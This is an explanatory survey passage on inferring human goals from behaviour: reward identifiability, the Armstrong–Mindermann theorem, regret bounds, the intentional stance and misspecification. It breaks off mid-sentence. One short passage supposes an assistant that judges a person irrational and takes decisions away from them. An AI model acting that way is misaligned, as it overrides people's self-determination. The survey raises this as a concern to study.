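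- In every other state, the agent can either stay put or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the value of the state.

For 1,000 states, this takes about ten experiments to find the best state, at most ten more for the worst, and about seven to place all the others to within 1% of the range.

Nobody can rebuild a person's world like this, and Amin and Singh call the assumption unrealistic. They therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 1,300 combinations, each pairing a single maze with a standard rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour. Even the best of these was, on average, wrong by more than 5 about the value of at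 least one square. Choosing several mazes in turn, each to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked well.

Cao and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that depend on the action as well as the state, and to agents that choose probabilistically. They prove that observing an agent in two environments can be enough to recover its reward function up to a constant. The environments may differ in what actions lead to, or only in how patient the agent is. Suppose the woman is in a hurry one morning and her discount factor falls to 0.5. Under R, the trip to the bakery is now worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 from home, so she has toast, but under R′ it is still worth 9, so she should walk. The observer can therefore learn more about her reward function from that morning than from many ordinary ones.

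*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments together cannot identify the reward if an observer can reshape it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and end up with the same new reward function. With three or more actions, such a match would require more equations to hold than there are numbers to adjust, so it rarely happens when the environments are very different. When they are nearly alike, the reward may be identifiable in theory, but this is of little use because small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward.

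### What each behavioural model leaves open

The amount of ambiguity depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the ambiguity under three standard models of the agent: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the version of maximum entropy that counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

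Of the three models, perfect optimality rules out the fewest possible goals. If the woman never errs, her walks to the bakery show only that toast is worth less than 9 to her. It could be worth 6 or −100. An observer who wanted to help her on a day when the bakery was closed wouldn't know whether to offer her toast. Under the other two models, she sometimes picks worse options, so the observer learns how all the options compare.

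For Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy, Skalse and Abate prove that exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave the policy the same. One is potential shaping. The other, which they call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time half the time. Being on time might be worth 10 to him and being late 0, or the reverse, because he likes reading at the stop. Either way, taking the bus is worth 5 on average. If walking is worth 4, he prefers the bus in both cases, so his choice doesn't reveal which outcome he values.

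Neither kind of change does any harm if the world and the discount factor stay the same. The remaining reward functions all rank every possible policy in the same order, so a machine could plan correctly with any of them. But if conditions change, their rankings may differ. If the bus company improves its service so that nine buses in ten are on time, the bus is worth 9 to the commuter who likes punctuality but only 1 to the one who likes reading, so the first should keep taking the bus and the second should walk.

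Skalse and Abate also prove that if the probabilities differ even slightly in a single state, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour are as wrong as possible about the new environment. This is possible because the amounts moved can be enormous. Adding a million to the value of an on-time bus and subtracting a million from the value of a late one leaves the average unchanged at even odds, but shifts it by 20,000 at 51 to 49. Changing the discount factor has the same effect through potential shaping, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.

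This result concerns what behaviour can guarantee. An observer with a sensible prior would give very little weight to the possibility that a man values punctual buses in the millions. But the observer has to bring that judgement to the data, and in less extreme cases, such as the man who likes reading, the observer may have no good grounds for a judgement.

### A hundred goals and two behaviours

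Potential shaping changes the reward and leaves the behaviour alone. An observer may also miss a goal because the record of the behaviour is poor. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, separate these two sources of uncertainty exactly:

H(goal | record) = H(goal | behaviour) + H(behaviour | record)

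H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The first term on the right measures *aliasing*, where different goals produce the same behaviour. The second measures *ambiguity* in a narrower sense than before, where different behaviours leave the same record.

Suppose a tower has 100 offices, each an equally likely destination, and a visitor takes the left lift to half of them and the right lift to the others. Identifying the visitor's office takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A guard who watches the lobby learns at most one bit, because a visitor can do only two things there, so at least 50 offices remain possible. A sharper camera would help a guard who couldn't see which lift the visitor took, but to narrow down those 50 offices, someone has to see where the visitor gets out.

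Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated both terms in 50,000 randomly generated situations. In each, an agent had one of five equally likely goals and chose the best of eight actions, whose results were partly random. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, saw only the final outcome, and learned 0.50 bits on average. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 of the remaining bits and aliasing for 0.14. An observer who could also see which action the agent chose would have had only the 0.14 bits left. A poor record can therefore leave far more uncertainty than aliasing does, and it is usually easier to fix. However, the proportions depend on how the researchers generated the situations, so they do not show which problem is bigger for people.

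The same analysis explains how people can learn from failed attempts. Suppose a control panel has two buttons, each of which produces the intended result 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the wires, so each button produces the other's result. The user now never gets what they want, but the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about their goal both before and after the swap. An observer who knows about the wiring can still work out the goal, as the toddlers did when the man walked into the cabinet doors.

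### When a false belief looks like a different goal

So far the agent has known the facts. If it can be mistaken, as Max was about his chocolate, the same action fits many combinations of beliefs and goals.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested how people handle this. In their films, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, and a building hides the Lebanese truck in the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

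The 16 participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most, then Korean, and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the film. They also thought he had probably expected to find it in the far spot.

An observer that assumes the student knows where everything is would get this wrong. If the film stopped as he came round the building, it would probably conclude that he was heading for the Lebanese truck, the one he likes least. When he turned back, it would have to treat the walk as a mistake or a change of mind. Baker and colleagues built a model that makes this assumption, called TrueBelief, which could not reproduce people's joint judgements about beliefs and desires.

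Their full model could. It represents the student as a planner with incomplete information, and works through three steps:

- What he can see depends on where he stands and what blocks his view.
- He updates his beliefs about the trucks from what he sees, using Bayes' rule.
- He chooses his next step by the Boltzmann formula, given those beliefs, how much he likes each truck and a small cost for walking.

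The observer then uses inverse planning to compare how well many combinations of initial beliefs and desires explain the route. Wanting Mexican food and expecting to find it explains both the walk round the building and the return, whereas wanting Korean food most would explain only the return.

Even the right model cannot fully separate belief from desire. Suppose checking the far spot takes the student 2 units of effort. He might be 60% sure that the Mexican truck is there and like it 4 units more than the Korean one, for an expected gain of 2.4. Or he might be only 25% sure but like it 10 units more, for an expected gain of 2.5. Either gain outweighs the effort, so his route would be the same. Other evidence about what he believes, such as his having walked past the far spot ten minutes earlier, can help the observer narrow this down. This is why the model tracks what the student can see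 as well as how he moves.

### Predicting an agent in conditions that nobody has seen

Sometimes an observer knows the goal and still can't predict what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study AI systems that always choose what they believe is best. They assume the observer can see what the system is trying to maximise, and that the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it has been working. They then ask which decisions an observer can rule out when that environment changes.

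The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1, to make as many patients healthy as possible. The outcome also depends on a patient's blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. In the recorded data, 40% of patients have Z = 1. All of them recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. Among the other 60%, a third recover with either treatment. Overall, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system prescribes treatment 1.

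A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets Z to 1. Treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice, since it worked for everybody with Z = 1. But people whose blood pressure is naturally at that level may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured, such as fitness. The record contains nothing about how the other 60% would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the disease that match every figure in the record and disagree about this:

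| Share of patients who recover | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | 40% | 60% |
| With Z set to 1, if the first model is true | 20% | 80% |
| With Z set to 1, if the second model is true | 80% | 40% |

A system that had learned the first model would keep prescribing treatment 1, while one that had learned the second would switch to treatment 0, even though both would have behaved identically until now.

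Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. The idea is to compare the worst case for one treatment with the best case for the other. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps only the patients whom it is known to help at Z = 1, who are 40% of the total. In the best case for treatment 0, it helps the 20% whom it is known to help at Z = 1 and also everyone in the unknown 60%. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is therefore

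0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment if the other one's worst-case advantage were above zero. Neither treatment's is, so the system might choose either.

The result depends on how much of the record resembles the new conditions. If 90% of patients had naturally had Z = 1, with the same recovery rates in that group, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 would have been 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. The observer could then have been certain that the system would not choose treatment 0. With these recovery rates, the observer can be certain of this only if more than two thirds of patients naturally had Z = 1.

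Records from several environments also narrow the range, while vaguer information about the change widens it. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. Knowing that the new patients are older and that 90% of them have Z = 1 doesn't help much either, because the reason for the difference might matter. The smallest possible advantages are then at least −0.55 and −1, so the observer still can't rule out any decision.

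The lower limits fall if we don't assume that the observer knows the goal. If the system has learned its own idea of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients who really are, the limits fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's idea of health relates to the real one, both limits fall to −1, and the behaviour carries no information about the choice.

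These limits allow for every causal model that fits the record, including some a doctor would dismiss at once. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about which unmeasured factors could be involved can tighten the limits. But the observer has to get those assumptions from somewhere other than the record, as with the commuter and his bus.

### How much more observation can settle

More observation of the same kind only makes the estimate of the policy more precise. Once the observer knows the policy, further mornings in the same park add nothing. Observing under different conditions can add a lot, depending on the conditions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two grids that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but learning only in the second leaves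 ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. An observer who can influence events might therefore learn more by arranging one well-chosen situation than by waiting for many ordinary ones.

Watching different people who share a goal can also help identify it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect people. Each person's demonstrations rule out some reward functions, so adding a person can shrink the remaining set but never enlarge it. One of the paper's guarantees holds even if nobody is close to expert, as long as the demonstrations together cover enough situations. But the method requires as input how far from optimal each person is.

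All of these methods also assume that the goal stays the same from one environment to the next. The woman who has toast on a hurried morning may be less patient than usual, or she may no longer like bread. Cao and colleagues' result offers a partial check. If two environments differ enough, either exactly one reward function, up to a constant, fits the behaviour in both, or none does. If none fits, the observer knows that some assumption is wrong, but not which one.

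Other questions cannot be settled by any amount of observation. Two goals that differ only in situations that never arise will never produce different behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove something similar about fairness. Whatever an AI system does, it could believe that a patient would have fared equally well under its decision had she belonged to a different social group, or it could believe that she would have fared much better or worse.

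An observer can sometimes act well without settling which goal is the right one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. Suppose an assistant must advise the commuter after the bus service improves, and knows only that each outcome is worth between 0 and 10 to him. The bus could now be worth anything from 1 to 9, while walking is still worth 4. Recommending the bus could leave him up to 3 worse off, and recommending the walk up to 5, so the assistant should recommend the bus. If a loss of 3 is too much to risk, it needs to find out more about him first.

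## Can a goal be inferred when the person's rationality is unknown?

So far the observer has known how the agent's goals turn into actions, but nobody knows this about a real person. Suppose a man says he is cutting down on biscuits. He walks past them in the supermarket, but eats several every afternoon at the office, where a colleague keeps an open tin. He might want to eat fewer biscuits and give in to temptation at work, as most people would conclude, or he might love biscuits and hate paying for them. To decide between these explanations, an observer needs to know when the man is acting on his goals and when he is failing to, but has only his behaviour as evidence.

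Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that when a person's rationality is unknown, an observer cannot infer their goals from behaviour alone, even with a general preference for simple explanations. The observer also needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake.

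### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair of functions. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants, and the *planner*, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including biases and mistakes. The behaviour we see is the policy p(R). Ng and Russell assume a planner that always chooses perfectly, but someone who forgets things or gives in to temptation has a different one.

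The observer has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. To isolate this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so it can predict everything the person will do. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. To prove this, they need only a planner that returns the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

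Suppose the man wants to eat fewer biscuits, wants to eat more, or doesn't care. He can buy biscuits in the shop or not, and eat them at the office or not, which makes four policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each of the three goals, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each goal, 16 of the 64 lead to what he actually does. If the observer considers all the planners equally probable, the man's behaviour has a probability of ¼ under every goal, so Bayes' rule leaves the observer's beliefs about his goal unchanged.

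Armstrong and Mindermann single out three *degenerate* pairs, which anyone could construct for any behaviour:

- The person is indifferent to everything. The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.
- The person is perfectly rational. The reward is 1 for doing exactly what the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
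- The person is perfectly anti-rational. The reward is −1 for doing exactly what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The everyday explanation also has a mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as one that flips the sign of the reward before using it. If we flip the reward as well, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. In the mirror image, the man wants as many biscuits as possible. He acts against this goal in the shop and fulfils it by mistake at the office.

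| Explanation | What the man wants | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Fewer biscuits | Close the tin |
| Mirror image | More biscuits | Put some in his trolley |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Nothing makes any difference |
| Perfectly rational | To do just what he does | Leave him alone |
| Perfectly anti-rational | To do anything else | Close the tin and put some in his trolley |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. Watching him in new places may not help either, because the previous section's results about second environments depend on knowing the planner, which we don't here. If the man takes three biscuits from a hotel buffet, he could again be doing what he wants or the opposite of what he wants, so all five explanations still fit. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count this as a third kind of unidentifiability, worse than the two Amin and Singh described. They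 see it as an instance of David Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from how they are without a further assumption.

### What ignorance could cost

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants may be unable to keep the damage small. Its *regret* is the best total reward it could have achieved for the person, minus the total it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which shows that whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

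The proof starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between the best total, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant achieves V, its regret is M − V. If the person instead wants the exact opposite, the best total becomes −m and the assistant achieves −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of that.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the result with a world of two states, only one of which has any value. Suppose the assistant controls the lid of the biscuit tin for eight hours, and the man gets a point for each hour the lid is the way he wants it. Leaving the tin open all day scores 8 or 0, depending on what he wants. Switching between open and closed every hour scores 4 in either case, and no other plan guarantees more.

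Everitt and colleagues studied robots with faulty reward signals. A robot that registers a high reward for being in the shower may have a broken sensor, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the wrong one. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), objected that the regret result was not really new, since an unknown planner plays the same role as an unknown fault.

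The result is also about the worst case, and gives no estimate of how likely that case is. Someone who thinks the man is a thousand times more likely to want fewer biscuits than more can reasonably close the tin. The danger arises only for an observer with no grounds for preferring one reward function to its opposite, so the main question is where such grounds could come from.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

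Scientists often face data that many theories fit, and they usually choose the simplest theory. This rule, known as Occam's razor, seems to easily rule out most of the bizarre planners above.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million 9s have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to list them all. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so an explanation that needs ten more bits than another starts out about a thousand times less probable.

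The proof that this fails to remove the degenerate pairs has three steps:

- Take the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour.
- Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. The program now produces the person's policy.
- Add a few instructions that turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "the reward is zero, and the planner ignores it and follows this policy".

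The new program is longer than the shortest one by at most a small fixed amount, c, so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest that fit. The mirror image is even easier to produce, because the program only has to add two minus signs. Adding them again restores the original, so neither version can be more than c longer than the other.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct explanation of a person and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Even then, c may be large enough to matter. If it were 20 bits, a simplicity prior could favour one pair over another by about a million to one, and the two would still be comparable under the theorem.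 But a simplicity prior would still barely distinguish the correct explanation from its mirror image, because "pick the action with the highest score" and "pick the action with the lowest score" are about equally long, and so are a rule that awards points for biscuits and one that deducts them.

More elaborate versions of the razor have similar problems. An observer could rule out the three degenerate pairs individually, but that would leave similar pairs, such as one in which a man is indifferent in shops and perfectly rational in offices. Penalising slow programs doesn't remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as a program that only reproduces the behaviour. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help because each degenerate pair already has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

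### What is proved and what is conjectured

These proofs show that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, and that a reward and its negative are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the *reasonable* pair, the one that matches human judgements about what someone wants and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate pairs, but this is a conjecture and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

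Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that the reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about mistakes. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. To describe anchoring properly, a planner has to include how strong it is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. A degenerate pair contains none of this, because it treats every action as equally right or equally wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

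However, a complex explanation can be the simplest available. Human behaviour is itself complex, so the shortest program that produces it must be long. If that program works by representing goals and a flawed way of pursuing them, it already contains the information about mistakes, so including that information adds no length.

The proved part of the argument would apply to physics too. A program that contained the real laws of nature and the starting conditions of the universe could compute everything that happens, then describe the universe as having a single law, "these events occur". This description would be nearly as simple as the true one, yet the existence of such descriptions hasn't stopped physicists from finding laws. The case against Occam's razor therefore depends heavily on the conjecture. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that a draft assumed this point without justifying it, but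 found the reply convincing.

A better reason to believe the conjecture than the long failure of philosophers is that the shortest program for a person probably doesn't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. It would contain hunger, habits, memories and much else, and somebody would have to decide which parts count as goals. For example, the pleasure the man takes in biscuits could be part of what he wants or part of what gets in his way. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image problem remains, because the proof about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

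### Harmless for prediction, but not for helping

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the theorem, compares the problem to a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angel theory, but nobody needs to refute it, because an engineer would get the same answers from it as from general relativity.

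The same is true of rival explanations of a person, as long as the observer only wants predictions. A biscuit company needs to know only how many biscuits the man will eat, and all five explanations predict the same number. But an assistant deciding whether to close the tin needs to know which explanation is right. One reader of the essay gives a more serious example. An assistant might decide that someone's coffee drinking is a mistake and help them cut down, but it might also notice that people who try heroin want more of it and conclude that never having tried it is the mistake.

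The man's purchases also can't show whether he has been manipulated. If an advertisement persuades him to buy a brand he used to ignore, he may be rational and now like the brand, or his tastes may be unchanged and the advertisement may have led him to act against them. His purchases are consistent with both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that an assistant which correctly judges someone to be irrational has a reason to take decisions away from them, since it could pursue their goals more efficiently than they do. Their mathematics doesn't represent self-determination, so unless somebody adds it, the assistant won't count taking it away as a loss.

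### What different assumptions provide

Every method that works in practice avoids the theorem by assuming something about the planner or the reward. Rawat and Rust describe how economists often assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Economists can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. For example, it is reasonable to assume that a tennis player's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, and to infer the player's beliefs from their serves.

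An observer can infer less about a person's goals when it assumes less about their rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what works. If the observer assumes only that their average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, it can generally learn their favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. If it instead assumes they are Boltzmann-rational, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often they have been in each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which people with limited time and knowledge can't do.

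An observer's assumption about when people act on their real goals can decide which goal it infers. Suppose one observer thinks that people do so when temptation is out of reach. It assumes that the man follows his goal 90% of the time in the shop, and that at the office he is as likely to eat biscuits as not, whatever he wants. If the two goals start out equally probable, walking past the biscuits in the shop makes it 9 to 1 that he wants fewer. A second observer thinks that people act on their real goals when their guard is down. It assumes that he follows his goal 90% of the time at the office, and that his choice in the shop is no evidence of his goal because he is worried about how his trolley looks. For this observer, eating biscuits at the office makes it 9 to 1 that he wants more.

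### Can a machine learn the assumptions from people?

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get just by watching behaviour. The toddlers who saw a man bump into the cabinet doors and treated it as a mistake were apparently already using such assumptions.

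*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* attributes this agreement to an evolved "empathy machine" that makes sense of others by treating them as like ourselves. "Thor is angry" is a simple explanation of thunder to somebody with this machinery, but for a computer that has to build the idea of anger from nothing, that explanation is far more complex than electromagnetism. Our explanations of one another also seem simple only because we already have most of what they require. The essay concludes that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still consider them fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong".

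The obvious remedy is to let the machine learn from what people say. Novels, advice columns and office gossip are full of judgements about who has made a mistake and what they were trying to do. A system that learned to predict these judgements would call the man's afternoon biscuits a lapse. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system is predicting what people would say about a case, and it can check its predictions against what they do say.

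But speech is behaviour too, so when the man says he is trying to cut down, a planner-reward pair has to explain that statement as well. He might be saying it because he wants to seem disciplined. To treat it as evidence of what he wants, the machine has to make the normative assumption that people are usually sincere and have some insight into their own goals. To learn from other people's opinions of him, it has to make another normative assumption, that what most people call a mistake probably is one.

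Learning from language therefore still requires assumptions, as the theorem shows, but makes them much easier to supply. The designers make a few broad decisions about whose word to trust, and the data supply the details, such as the strength of anchoring for chocolate and for wine. A wrong decision could still do harm, as could a small error in the resulting model of behaviour. How far human judgements deserve this trust depends partly on whether there is a fact for them to be right about.

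### Is there a fact to be found?

The philosopher Dennett (1981) approached the question in *True Believers* through a strategy for predicting behaviour that he called the *intentional stance*. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For people, the list of wants begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires.

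If we attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they would explain, we seem to include too many things. We could say that the lectern in Dennett's lecture room doesn't move because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this explanation gives us no new predictions, because we already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

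We can often predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires. If we overhear a woman's side of a phone call, in which she learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine, we can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian physicist might make the same prediction by tracking countless particles, but if it never thought in terms of beliefs and desires, it would miss a real pattern in people's behavior.

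The degenerate pairs have the same fault as the lectern example. Saying that the man wants to do exactly what he does predicts nothing that a list of his actions wouldn't. The mirror image is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it predicts his behaviour as well as the everyday explanation does. Dennett's strategy excludes it by having the observer attribute the desires that a person *ought* to have, which is a normative assumption.

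Dennett considers the possibility that two radically different interpretations of a human being could work equally well to be negligible in practice. This is plausible for interpretations that somebody might reach by trying to understand a person. But a machine that searches through every possible pair of a goal and a way of choosing actions needs a criterion for ruling out the pairs created by reversing both, in which the person has the opposite goal and chooses the actions that serve it worst.

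Dennett also accepts that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes and wants, as may happen when people contradict or deceive themselves. The man with the biscuits could be such a case, or he might form a definite preference only when somebody asks him.

#### Charity and humanity

Philosophers of language have a similar problem with two unknowns. Someone who meets speakers of a completely unfamiliar language can't tell what their words mean without knowing what they believe, or what they believe without understanding their words. The philosopher Donald Davidson's answer, according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speakers' beliefs are largely consistent, largely true by the interpreter's own standards, and connected to the things around them. If they keep making the same sound when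 a rabbit appears, the sound probably has something to do with rabbits. The interpreter can later revise any particular guess but not the principle itself, because Davidson thought interpretation was impossible without it.

Under Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity*, from 1973, an interpreter attributes to another person the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would have in that person's circumstances. An interpreter using a crude version of charity would credit the man who groped for a spoon through a small hole with the true belief that the box had a flap, which makes his groping senseless. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter would instead attribute to him the mistake that any of us might have made from where he was standing. (Davidson's version of charity is less crude and may also get this case right, since it connects beliefs to their causes.) To apply the principle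 of humanity, a machine would have to know how the situation would look to a human, since it can't rely on how the situation would look to itself.

Davidson expected that several interpretations of a person would always fit equally well, and he compared them to temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers, but nothing important depends on which we use. The comparison works for rewards that differ only in their units, but not for a reward and its negative. Those rank outcomes in opposite orders, whereas switching temperature scales never changes which of two cups is hotter.

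A reader of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues for realism about preferences by comparing them to temperature. Even if we invented a scale that ran backwards, one cup would still be hotter than the other, and the reader's preference for a happy life over one of agony is equally a fact. The reply was that we have specific preferences in a subjective sense, but a generic outside observer would not find them in us. The reader seems to have the stronger case on agony, because an observer who understood feelings would have evidence beyond the policy, and the theorem covers only the policy. But feelings may not settle the question of the biscuits, because the man could both enjoy eating them and regret it.

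#### Does the answer depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. It criticises a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well the assumption that it is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese in a maze gets a high score. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese can't be told apart from one wandering about. When there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that the score describes how well a system fits the model researchers have chosen, and that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

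*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that, for nearly all systems that turn inputs into outputs, whether they have a goal in any meaningful sense depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

The missing cheese shows that behaviour can fail to reveal a goal, but the goal may still exist, since the two mice might well behave differently if the cheese were put back. The question of which cheese the mouse wants is harder, because a mouse may have no attitude to some of the distinctions we can draw. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures altogether, but want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where suitable.

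*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a standard for living things that doesn't depend on an observer. Some courses of events keep an organism going and others lead to its breakdown, and an organism is directed at a goal insofar as it tends to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive. On this view, a starving animal is failing at something regardless of what anyone thinks. But the standard is little help to an assistant, because people want many things they don't need to survive, such as the man's biscuits.

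### How much do people's judgements vary?

If the goal inferred from a person's behaviour depends even partly on the interpreter, a machine that learns from people will learn their disagreements too. Armstrong and Mindermann collect some evidence of such disagreements. In 1984, Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences, which she related to different cultural ideas of what a person is.

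In 1974, Slovic and Tversky studied people's opinions of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent under standard decision theory, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds.

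Even the order of the questions can affect the answers, as Schuman and Ludwig showed in 1983 for people's reports of their own values. They didn't test judgements of rationality, but a machine that learned from what people say about themselves could pick up the same effect. People are also partly blind to their own biases, so asking the man whether he is being irrational may tell us little.

These studies are few and mostly old, and they show that judgements vary but not by how much. Agreement is probably high in simple cases, such as a man bumping into cabinet doors, and lower for dieting, gambling or religious fasting, where calling a choice a mistake can mean taking sides. An observer who had never heard of fasting would think that a hungry woman refusing a meal needed help to eat. A machine trained on data from many cultures would recognise the fast, but its data would also show that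 some people consider it a mistake and others don't. Those data would not determine whether the machine should follow the majority or defer to the woman.

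## How far does a slightly wrong model of human behaviour mislead?

Even if an observer has good grounds for its general assumptions about when people act on their goals and when they slip, its behavioural model will be wrong in some details, because no formula describes exactly how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the observer will still infer a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. More data of the same kind won't correct this.

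If small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred goal, researchers can improve their models gradually and expect better results. But if small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the goal, even a very good model could be dangerous. Skalse and Abate find that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is highly sensitive to errors in the model. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan are more optimistic.

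### When are two reward functions close?

Subtracting one set of rewards from the other is a poor test of whether they represent the same preferences. A change of units alters the numbers but not what the person wants. And if one man gets a reward of 0.001 from coffee and nothing from tea, while another gets the reverse, their numbers are almost identical but they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

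Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called the STARC distance, which depends on how two reward functions rank policies:

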